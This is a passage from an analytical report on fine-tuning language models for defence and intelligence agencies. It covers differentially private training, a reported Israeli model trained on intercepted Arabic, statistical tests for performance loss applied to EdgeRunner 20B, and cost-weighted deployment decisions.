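An agency could instead train a separate LoRA addition on each compartment and load only those an analyst may use. This is much safer, because the other compartments' records never affect the weights she uses. But *Permit* (2026) warns that the overhead grows with the number of roles and permission levels. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of access. The agency would have to either train a version for each combination in use or combine separately trained additions and test whether they work together.

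### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose X and X′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, and M is the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results Y,

P(M(X) is in Y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) is in Y) + δ.

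The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strong the limit is, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other parameter, δ, is a small extra allowance, often 0.00001. At ε = 1, including a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 5, the factor is 148, so a result with a 0.01% chance without the record could have about a 1.5% chance with it.

At each training step, the usual method for protecting sensitive data calculates the gradient for every example separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C. It then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides the remaining influence. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this defends against an attacker who has the weights, which is more protection than necessary when users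 see only the model's answers. An agency may need that stronger protection if it runs the model on a laptop that an enemy could capture.

Noor and colleagues recovered none of the values they tested for from four models trained privately at ε = 5, even after 50 repetitions. Clipping without noise protected the values much less reliably, and on Gemma-3-1B it raised the share recovered at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

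The mathematical guarantee alone does not imply such a good result. It covers one training example at a time, and for a name that appears in 50 examples the general bound replaces ε with 50ε. At ε = 5, that gives a factor of e^250, which guarantees no meaningful protection. The finding of zero therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and a stronger attack might recover something.

Private training also made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one statement implies another, Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.5% to 73.8% and Llama-3.2-1B from 78.8% to 47.4%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. These losses may be larger than necessary, because Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate for private and ordinary training. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an older experiment in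 which accuracy on the same task fell by only 3.6 points, using a procedure developed for private training and a looser ε of 8.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid when the aim is to teach rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With it, at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. They also fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles and used software to check the claims in articles the model then wrote. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private training, the share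 was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8.

Differential privacy is designed to limit how much any one document influences a model, so it conflicts with an agency's aim of having the model learn a single informant's report. Training with differential privacy is better suited to vocabulary and report formats, which recur across thousands of documents.

Private training can also damage calibration. In the 2022 experiments, expected calibration error on a question-answering task rose from 0.028 to 0.149 at ε = 8, while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 85.0%. The privately trained models were overconfident, and clipping seemed to be a major cause. Adjusting the confidence figures afterwards, using separate data and the same privacy method, reduced the error to 0.031. In text generation, however, Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spread the model's probability over more possible next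 words. The two results can both be right, because the models in the 2022 experiments chose between a few labels. An agency would have to measure the effect on its own task.

### The Israeli model trained on intercepted Arabic

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The main accounts are Davies and Abraham's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) and +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

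The evidence that the project existed is strong. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had also described it in a public lecture. He said the team set out to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had. A single source put the training data at 100 billion words, obtained partly through surveillance. If that figure is right, the project used roughly a thousand times as much text as TRAC or *SALUTE* did for continued pretraining.

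Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had deployed the model or how it would use it. Sources expected the model to answer questions about specific people. +972 Magazine inferred from the army's use of smaller language models that this one would lead to more arrests. The army did not answer specific questions and said only that it uses technology through a rigorous process to ensure accuracy. No one has published figures for the model's accuracy, calibration or leakage.

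The reasons for training are better documented. According to Sayedoff, existing models could handle formal written Arabic but not spoken dialects, and OpenAI had refused to let the unit integrate its model into an offline system. A source added that transcripts of spoken Arabic hardly exist on the internet. Retrieval could not have solved the dialect problem, because a model that doesn't understand a dialect will not understand retrieved conversations in it.

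Training on raw conversations can teach a model a dialect, but it can also make the model store facts about the speakers. Names and phone numbers probably recur across millions of intercepted calls, and smaller models have leaked such details when they were repeated in the training data. If the model then answers a question about a person from memory, an officer may have no conversation to check the answer against. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch warned that such guesses could incriminate people, and objected to the use of private conversations from people whom nobody suspected of a crime. Intelligence sources considered the number of arrests that such tools make possible a more pressing problem than their accuracy.

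### Whether specialised models age too quickly

The strongest practical argument against specialisation is that general models may catch up before an agency has recovered its costs. When Jeong and colleagues were writing in 2024, the general Llama-3-8B already scored higher on a public medical leaderboard than a specialised 70-billion-weight model built on an earlier Llama. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversaw the move away from Claude, told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week.

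If specialisation adds g points and the best available general model improves by r points a month, the specialised model's lead lasts g/r months from the release of its starting model. With a gain of 7 points and an improvement of half a point a month, the lead lasts 14 months. If training, testing and security approval take six of those months, the agency has eight months of use. It can then repeat the training on a newer model with the same data, but it has to pay for the computing and testing again. LoRA adapters can't be moved to the newer model because they fit only the weights they were trained with, whereas a document store works with any model.

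Offline use partly answers the objection. On a submarine, r is the rate at which small open models improve and the navy can install them, and that rate could be low. The specialised model still has to outperform a small general model with retrieval.

Secrecy is a reason to give a model private information, but not in itself a reason to train it on that information. Although r is close to zero for facts that no public text contains, such as an agency's unpublished acronyms, the next general model can still look them up and will probably make better use of what it finds.

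The case for training is strongest where retrieval fails. Retrieval may miss a report when an analyst asks about fuel and the report calls it only "Class III", although training the embedding model might fix that. It can also fail when a task depends on a pattern spread over more reports than fit in a prompt, or on a skill such as following a dialect or reading damaged transcripts. The gain from training a model in such a skill could last until general models acquire it, which may take a long time if the necessary examples are not public.

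## How to test whether specialisation has made a model worse

To test for damage, an evaluator asks the general model and the specialised one the same questions and compares their answers to each one. Everything except the training should match: the prompts, the available documents and tools, the software that runs the models and the degree of compression.

Differences in test set-up can easily outweigh the effect of training. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a compressed version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which scored 18% on average, against 57% for the original. They suspect a software bug, because the compressed model did much better when they ran it with a different program. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised a model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 23% to 57% by changing only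 the rule for picking the final answer out of its text. Specialised models often answer in a new style, so a scoring rule written for the general model could show a loss when only the format has changed.

Using the same prompt for both models can be unfair to one, as Jeong and colleagues found with medical models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends identical scoring in every case but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. An agency can reasonably run the test twice, once with the prompt its staff will use and once with the best prompt it can find for each model.

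### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose that, out of n questions, b went from right to wrong after specialisation and c went from wrong to right. Accuracy has then fallen by (b − c)/n. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to decide which model is better. If specialisation made no difference overall, each of the b + c changed questions was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test (1947) gives the p-value, which is the probability that coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

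Kübler and colleagues used this test on Llama 3.1 8B after compressing its working memory. Accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by only 0.79 percentage points. Their figures imply that about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions, would have had a standard error of about 0.44 points instead of 0.19, making the same loss hard to tell from chance.

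Some answers change for no important reason. When Kübler and colleagues reran the uncompressed model, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, even with random sampling turned off. Moving to other hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so these changes were not a sign of damage.

But an unchanged score can hide real losses, as Harmon and colleagues pointed out. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The scores were identical in 145 of them, but some answers had changed in 128 of those 145. An evaluator should therefore report b and c as well as the difference between them, and read the questions that went wrong.

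### EdgeRunner 20B and its starting model

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed comparison of the model of that name with its starting model, gpt-oss-20b. The developers trained EdgeRunner 20B on 1.6 million question-and-answer records, which language models had written from military documents. They then gave both models six general tests at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and report no significant loss in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

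The published results are errors relative to a baseline instead of plain scores. The caption for the general results lists GPT-5 as the baseline, but the row of zeros belongs to gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, so that is the real baseline.

"No significant loss" means only that chance could explain the difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, EdgeRunner 20B made 28% more errors than the original model at medium effort. The standard error was about 26 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% fewer errors to 78% more. Judging by the published error bars, the original got about 43 questions wrong and EdgeRunner 20B about 55, so accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

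A paired test might have given a clearer answer. The published p-values match those of an unpaired test, which gives 0.22 for this comparison. The original model made 43 errors and EdgeRunner 20B made 55, and the result of a paired test depends on how many of those errors were on the same questions. If the models differed on 30 questions, with the original right on 21 and EdgeRunner 20B on nine, the loss would be significant (p = 0.04). If they differed on 50, split 31 to 19, it would not be (p = 0.12). The company could do a paired test with its existing records, without running either model again.

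The only statistically significant loss was on GSM8K at low effort, where EdgeRunner 20B got about 137 of 1,319 questions wrong and the original model about 106 (p = 0.037). This loss may also be due to chance. If the model had not changed, 18 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one significant difference on average (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). Half of these differences would be gains, so the chance of at least one false loss is about 37%, assuming the tests are independent.

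The direction of the results supports the company's view that general ability held up. EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than the original in nine comparisons, fewer in eight and the same number in one, roughly as expected if training had done little general harm. But four of the six tests are multiple choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning did most of its damage on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or mathematical solutions, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The tests also don't cover foreign languages, calibration or altered inputs.

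### EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5

FitzGerald and colleagues also claim that EdgeRunner 20B matches or exceeds GPT-5 on military tasks, with two exceptions. They used four tests. The company wrote three of them with AI assistance, and Army officers checked those three. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth without AI. The table compares the two models at the same level of effort, using ratios calculated from the published errors. A minus sign means EdgeRunner 20B made fewer errors.

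| Test | Questions (times asked) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 (3) | −5% (p = 0.75) | −27% (p = 0.10) | −35% (p = 0.02) |
| Combat medic | 446 (2) | −8% (p = 0.57) | +32% (p = 0.08) | +69% (p = 0.002) |
| Cyber operations | 142 (3) | +24% (p = 0.51) | +39% (p = 0.42) | −9% (p = 0.81) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 (1) | +5% (p = 0.002) | −5% (p = 0.003) | −5% (p = 0.005) |

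EdgeRunner 20B has three significant wins, two significant losses and seven ties. The company's claim counts the ties as matches. On the combat-medic test at medium effort, which the company recommends for general use, EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5. The standard error is 22 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from 11% fewer errors to 75% more. This result is too uncertain to show that the two models are equally good at a task where mistakes can kill, and the best estimate is that the military model is clearly worse.

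More reasoning also seems to have made EdgeRunner 20B worse on the medic questions. The model made about 24% more errors at high reasoning effort than at low effort, while GPT-5 improved as its effort increased.

The claim is much stronger for general military knowledge, where 5,000 questions gave a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. The two models are close there, which is a considerable achievement for a model that can run on a laptop. EdgeRunner 20B may have had some advantage in style, because the company adapted its method for generating training data to produce the test questions. (It searched for exact and near matches between the two sets and removed them.)

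A larger omission is that the military results include no score for gpt-oss-20b. The comparison with GPT-5 helps a buyer choose between the two products, but it doesn't measure how much the 1.6 million records improved the model. An agency needs that figure to weigh the gain from specialisation against any loss.

FitzGerald and colleagues deserve credit for publishing error bars, which many developers leave out. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST introduced a draft guide to this kind of testing in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not drawing conclusions beyond what a test covers.

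### Non-inferiority tests

A small enough test will almost never find a significant loss, so a developer who treats "not significant" as "no loss" has a reason to test less. A non-inferiority test removes this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin m, the largest loss the agency would tolerate. The test assumes that the specialised model is worse by at least m, and the model passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version for two models tested on the same data.

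At the usual one-sided 5% level, the model passes if

measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < m.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and the measured loss is 0.5 points. With a standard error of 0.8, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 1.8 points and the model passes. With a standard error of 1.5, the bound is 3.0 points and the model fails, although an ordinary test would find no significant loss in either case.

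The number of questions needed depends on d, the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. Score each question 1 if only the general model is right, −1 if only the specialised model is right, and 0 otherwise. If the models are equally accurate, these scores have a variance of d, so the standard error of their average over n questions is √(d/n). For an equally good model to pass 80% of the time, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Squaring and rearranging gives

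n = 6.18 × d / m².

With d = 0.2 and a 2-point margin, the test needs 6.18 × 0.2 / 0.02², or about 3,100 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number. d can be higher for specialised models. In Buskila's medical experiment, the two models differed on 375 of 1,273 questions, so d was 0.29 and a 2-point margin would need about 4,550 questions.

The next table rearranges the formula to give the smallest margin that tests the size of EdgeRunner's could support. The calculation counts each question once and scores each answer as either right or wrong.

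| Test | Questions | Smallest margin if d = 0.1 | Smallest margin if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 142 | 6.6 points | 9.3 points |
| Combat arms | 180 | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Combat medic | 446 | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

If a specialised model is as good as the original, a test with 142 questions could reliably rule out only a loss of more than about 9 points. Such a test might be enough to reject a disastrous model, but few agencies would regard a 9-point loss as negligible.

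These are minimum figures. If the specialised model really is 1 point worse, a 2-point margin leaves only 1 point to spare, and the requirement rises from 3,100 questions to about 12,400. If it is 1 point *better*, about 1,400 are enough. (Singh uses the same formula to plan tests of equivalence, which must rule out a large difference in either direction. Strictly, that requires 8.56 in place of 6.18.)

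The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing any results, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough for a favoured model to pass. Developers rarely fix it in advance. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none rested on a margin set in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on 542 programming tasks, but acknowledges that this was chosen after the results were known.

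Evaluators can save money by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a 12,032-question test with a little randomness, and 5,604 of the questions never switched between right and wrong. Removing those questions nearly halved the test, which still caught 2,116 of the 2,472 changes that heavy compression caused. Dropping questions is riskier when testing for the effects of specialisation, because training can erase a fact that the general model always got right, and the test will miss that loss if the question about it has been dropped.

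### Repeated and related questions

The company asked each cyber question three times, which gave 426 answers but less information than 426 different questions would have. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but the result still depends on which questions the expert happened to write.

Suppose d is 0.2, with 0.12 of this variance coming from lasting differences between questions and 0.08 from randomness between runs. Asking 142 questions once gives a standard error of √(0.2/142), or 3.8 points. Asking them three times gives √((0.12 + 0.08/3)/142), or 3.2 points. Further repetition could not bring it below 2.9 points, but asking 426 different questions once would give 2.2 points.

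NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and repeated runs can measure it as precisely as the evaluator likes. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that someone might ask. An agency usually cares about generalised accuracy, because its staff will ask different questions from the 142 in the test. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

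The guidance recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. In NIST's trial with 22 language models and three tests, the method usually gave narrower error bars than simple averages. It relies on more assumptions, which the evaluator has to check, but it can also help identify faulty questions.

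Related questions cause a similar problem. If ten questions come from one manual and the specialised model has learned that manual badly, it may get all ten wrong. A common approximation for the effective number of questions is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between the results for questions from the same document. With 3,000 questions, ten per document and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 3,000 / 2.8, or about 1,070. A test that seemed large enough for a 2-point margin is then suitable only for one of about 3.4 points. EdgeRunner's method generates several questions from each document, so its 5,000 questions may be worth considerably fewer, and the published results mention no adjustment for this. MA-Bench, which draws all its requirements from only ten scenarios, has the same problem in a more severe form.

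An evaluator can deal with this by calculating the standard error from whole documents or scenarios instead of single questions. Writing fewer questions about each document and covering more documents is even better.

### Testing for many losses at once

An agency will want separate tests of general knowledge, languages, robustness, calibration and refusals, but running more tests produces more false alarms. Holm's correction limits the chance of getting any false alarms to 5%. The evaluator sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

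For EdgeRunner's 18 general comparisons, the first threshold is 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The GSM8K loss has a p-value of 0.037, so it is no longer significant. Among the 12 comparisons with GPT-5, both losses and the two narrow wins on general military knowledge remain significant, but the win on combat arms does not. The combat-medic loss at high effort is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change other published conclusions too. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) examined a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

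Correction makes real losses harder to detect. After Holm's correction, the GSM8K result is not good evidence of damage, but it isn't evidence of safety either. Testing school mathematics again with new questions would be sensible and take little effort.

Non-inferiority tests follow different rules because a false positive means approving a damaged model. If the agency approves a model only when it passes every test, the agency doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, since a model with an unacceptable loss in one area still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that area. But an undamaged model with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 26% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, the agency would need about 1.9 times as many questions in each test.

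If the agency would count a pass on any one test as a success, it needs to correct for the number of tests. In the study of compressed programming models, some results passed the non-inferiority test at first, but their p-values rose to 0.051, just above the limit, after Holm's correction for four model sizes.

The best way to combine several tests into one verdict depends on how the damage is spread. In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, pooling all the questions worked best when damage was spread evenly, while looking for the largest drop worked best when only one test was affected. An agency that has seen a model lose its ability in Russian but keep its general knowledge would want to use both methods. Any average should also cover the same tests before and after training, unlike the one reported in *SALUTE*.

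### Correcting for the judge model's mistakes

None of these calculations accounts for mistakes in grading. For the military tests, FitzGerald and colleagues used a judge model built on Llama 3.3 70B to mark each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. Adding questions would make the average mark more precise, but it would not remove any bias in the judge model towards one model's style.

The evaluator can measure how much the judge model's preference distorts the comparison by having people grade a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the judge model gives the specialised model a 5-point lead over 2,000 questions. If it overstates the lead by 3 points compared with human graders on a sample of 200 of those questions, the corrected lead is 2 points.

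The correction has its own error because it rests on only 200 questions. If the human and judge comparisons differ by one mark on 15% of those questions, the correction's standard error is roughly √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points, so the corrected lead could easily be zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, free software that makes this kind of correction and calculates the uncertainty. The paper cites earlier work that found the method performs poorly with very few human grades.

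The order of the answers can also matter when a judge model grades them in batches. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) described this kind of grading with a statistical model in which each verdict depends on the previous few. In 100 new batches, 34 of the 36 patterns checked fell within the range the statistical model predicted. If an evaluator always puts the general model's answers first, this dependence could look like a difference in quality. Shuffling the answers and averaging over several orders reduces the risk, as does grading each answer separately.

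### Plotting gain against loss during training

A test of the finished model can reveal damage, but by then the developer may have discarded a better version. Developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one on both military and general questions. They can then plot each checkpoint's gain on military questions against its loss on general ones. A checkpoint is not worth keeping if another has gained at least as much and lost less. The remaining checkpoints form the frontier, which shows the smallest loss available for each level of gain.

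The chemistry results from Joshi and colleagues lie on such a curve. The cautious settings lost 1.4 points on old tasks, and the settings with the best chemistry score lost 8.5. A version between them gained 35.6 points in chemistry and lost about 3 on old tasks. Moving from the cautious settings to those with the best chemistry score loses about 3 points on old tasks for each extra point in chemistry.

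Checkpoints from a single training run may not include a good one. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting begins early in training, so stopping sooner does not prevent it. A developer also has to try several learning rates. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) drew its curves by varying the main settings of each training method, and found that a method that updates only a small, selected part of a model's memory learned more and forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA.

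The search need not take many training runs. Joshi and colleagues propose starting with small batches and a medium learning rate, then lowering the rate if the model loses more than 2 points on old tasks and raising it otherwise. When they applied this rule to their existing results, it needed only four of the 21 combinations they had tried. It found the best combination for chemistry and for tool use. On the bar exam questions, its choice was 2.7 points worse than the best, counting gain and loss together.

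EdgeRunner's published training runs show half of this picture. The company made more than 40 full runs and reports military results for nine. In three that differed only in learning rate, the model made 13%, 56% and 128% more errors on general military knowledge than the released version as the rate rose from one to five to ten millionths. Training too fast therefore did harm even in the model's own field. A run with a single pass through the data made only 1.6% more errors than the released version, which had ten passes, and that gap is smaller than its standard error. (The two runs also differed in batch size and in the format of the training examples.)

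FitzGerald and colleagues say that five to ten training passes gave the best balance between military and general performance, but they don't publish general scores for the other runs. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the model trained for one pass lost less general ability, which might have made it the better choice.

Choosing among many runs also inflates the chosen model's score. If 40 equally good models each had an independent standard error of 3 points, the best would score about 6 points above its true ability by luck alone. Real runs are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller. Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing the checkpoint with one set of questions and reporting its results on another set they have not used before. Joshi and colleagues did this for most of their tests, but their tool-use test had only 97 questions,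 too few to divide.

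## Deciding whether a specialised model is fit for defence or intelligence use

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between a general model and a specialised one when some errors do far more harm than others. In an invented example, an office uses a model to assess reports of troop movements. Of every 100 reports, 95 are routine and five are novel, meaning that they describe something the adversary has not done before. An error on a novel report does 20 times as much harm as an error on a routine one.

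| | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on routine reports | 82% | 90% |
| Right on novel reports | 70% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| Cost of routine errors per 100 reports | 17.1 | 9.5 |
| Cost of novel errors per 100 reports | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Total cost per 100 reports | 47.1 | 59.5 |

The specialised model makes fewer errors, but they cause the office 26% more loss in total. Its accuracy is 8 points higher on routine reports, which reduces the loss by 7.6 units, but 20 points lower on novel reports, which increases it by 20 units. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of AI agents, points out that an aggregate accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors.

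In general, the specialised model is the worse choice when

s × k × (loss on novel cases) > (1 − s) × (gain on routine cases),

where s is the share of cases that are novel and k is the cost of a novel error divided by the cost of a routine one. With k at 20, the specialised model becomes the worse choice once novel cases exceed about 2% of the work. With s at 5%, it does so once a novel error costs more than 7.6 times as much as a routine one.

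### Estimating the share of novel cases and the cost of errors

The office can estimate s by taking a random sample of past reports and having experienced analysts label each one routine or novel before they see any model's answers. If they find 10 novel reports among 500, the estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.7%, so the office still wouldn't know which model to choose. If they find none among 300, the share is probably below 1%. (When a sample of n contains no novel cases, a rough upper limit at 95% confidence is 3/n.)

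Past reports may be a poor guide to wartime, when the model matters most. An archive from a quiet decade contains few new tactics, but an adversary at war changes its tactics on purpose. The office should therefore make separate estimates for peacetime and war, and may decide to use a different model for each.

The harm from errors is harder to estimate because there is no standard measure of the harm an intelligence failure causes. The office can ask the people who would bear the consequences to compare errors, for example by asking a commander how many wrong routine assessments she would accept to avoid missing one new tactic. Commanders will give different numbers, but they may not need to agree. If novel cases are 5% of the work and the answers range from 10 to 50, every answer is above the threshold of 7.6, so the general model is the better choice for all of the commanders.

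Suppose instead that the office cannot tell whether novel cases are 1% or 5% of its work. At 1%, the specialised model reduces losses by 3.9 units per 100 reports, and at 5% it increases them by 12.4. The office should switch to the specialised model only if it is more than 76% sure that the lower figure is right (12.4 / (3.9 + 12.4)). However, comparing average losses treats one disaster as equal to some number of small mistakes. Few governments would accept that where a wrong answer could start a war, and a fixed cap on the rate of such errors makes more sense.

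The office could also use both models. If staff recognised every novel report and sent it to the general model, the cost would fall to 39.5 units, lower than with either model alone. They would have to recognise at least 62% of the novel reports for this approach to do better than using only the general model. Mistakenly sending a tenth of the routine reports to the general model would add only about 0.8 units. Staff should not rely on the specialised model's confidence to sort the reports unless tests have shown that its confidence falls on novel ones.

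### A sequence of tests

An agency can get these figures from a series of tests, starting with cheap ones that many people can help with. It first has to define the task and its limits. "Summarising English-language supply reports of up to 20 pages, for analysts who can open the originals" is specific enough to test, while "Helping intelligence analysts" is too vague. The specific definition also makes clear that the agency has not approved the model for choosing targets. *AI-GRACE* recommends writing down the claim to test, the method, the pass mark, the users, the workload, the model version and the treatment of uncertainty. A written definition can't stop staff from using the model for other tasks once they have it.

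The agency should then use the costs to set its non-inferiority margins, before anyone knows the results. In the example, a specialised model that gains 8 points on routine reports can lose up to 7.6 points on novel ones before it becomes the worse choice. A cautious agency might set the margin at 5 points, because the gain could be smaller than expected. Under the sample-size formula for non-inferiority tests, testing for a 5-point margin would take about 740 novel questions if the two models differ on 30% of them. Few agencies have that many. The agency also needs margins for languages, calibration and both kinds of refusal error, though it could still miss losses in abilities it didn't list.

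The first round of tests can use unclassified substitutes, such as declassified reports, records of exercises and invented documents, much as the Pentagon planned to begin a training trial with commercial satellite images. This allows more people to write and grade the questions, and outside experts to criticise them. Substitutes are better for detecting harm from specialisation than for measuring its benefits. If the model has become worse at Russian or started refusing ordinary requests, public material will usually reveal the problem, and the agency can reject the model without using up scarce classified test data. But a model trained on secret reports may show little of its advantage on public ones.

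Results from tests on substitute material, such as invented reports, apply only in part to real use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that test evidence supports a claim about a system in use only to the extent that the tested version, conditions, sampled cases and measures match real operations. Invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones, and their writers may unintentionally include every fact needed for the answer.

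The agency therefore has to repeat the comparison on classified data, using the network, hardware, compression and document store that its staff will use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) was written for other kinds of AI, but its rule on test data is useful here. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data, that developers never see, and that includes both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Even so, classified records describe the past, so a test based on them can miss a weakness that matters only in a future war. The agency may also never learn the right answer to many of the questions in those records.

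### Testing analysts with the model

Most offices will have a person check the model's answers, so the errors that matter are the ones that person misses. Suppose analysts catch half of the general model's errors in the cost example, weighted by cost. They would have to catch 60% of the specialised model's errors, weighted the same way, for the office to be no worse off than with the general model.

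Analysts might well catch fewer of the specialised model's errors. It makes 12 per 100 reports instead of 18.6, so they get less practice at finding them, and it writes like a competent colleague. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Lauren Kahn, who studies it at Georgetown University and used to work at the Pentagon, described a related problem when the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Each model fails in its own way, and users learn by trial and error which answers to check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Kahn said that people would check for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The same could happen after an agency specialises a model, perhaps more easily, because the screen looks the same and staff may not realise that anything has changed.

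To measure how a specialised model affects analysts' work, an evaluator can randomly assign analysts to work without a model, with the general model or with the specialised one, on cases with known answers. The analysts should not know which model they have. The evaluator then records how accurate the final assessments are, how long they take, how many of the model's errors the analysts correct and how many of its right answers they overturn. Some cases should contain an error that a careful reader could find by opening the source document. The number of analysts matters as much as the number of cases, because one careless person can miss 50 errors in the same way.

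The Pentagon's manual also directs testers to examine whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice and respond to unexpected behaviour. These questions matter for a specialised model because its worst errors are likely to come on unfamiliar inputs. An evaluator could mix a few novel reports into many routine ones, without warning the analysts, and see whether they slow down.

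Analysts probably check more carefully in trials like this than they normally would, because they know someone is observing them. A two-week trial also can't show how much they will still check after six months of mostly correct answers. Even so, a trial's results can overturn those of all the earlier stages. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

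### Restricted use and retesting

The agency can first give a model that passes to a small group of users, for tasks where errors do little harm, and have a person check every answer. It can also run the model alongside the existing method and compare the two before anyone acts on the new answers. Staff can label real requests as they arrive during this period, which gives a better estimate of s. The agency can easily end the trial if the general model remains installed. Under the manual, testers are expected to support ways of returning a system to an earlier version when problems appear.

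A trial without serious mistakes provides little evidence about rare errors. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.3%. There may also be no crisis during the trial. Another risk is that restricted use will expand without a new decision, as more offices ask for a tool that seems to work.

The agency has to test again whenever something changes. If the weights change, it has to repeat the full sequence, including the trial with analysts. For a new prompt or document store, part of the sequence may be enough. The manual also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another platform. Performance can also fall if the adversary changes, even when the model hasn't, so the agency has to keep checking a sample of answers.

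If a developer submits many versions of a model, one may pass by chance, even if the test is hidden. The agency can limit this by reporting only a pass or a fail, restricting the number of attempts and adding new questions each time.

### American rules as of December 2026

The most detailed American rules for testing military AI do not cover language models. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until testing procedures for them mature, although it defines "hallucination" and mentions it as something test plans must account for. An agency can use the manual's methods to test a fine-tuned language model, but the manual does not require it to.

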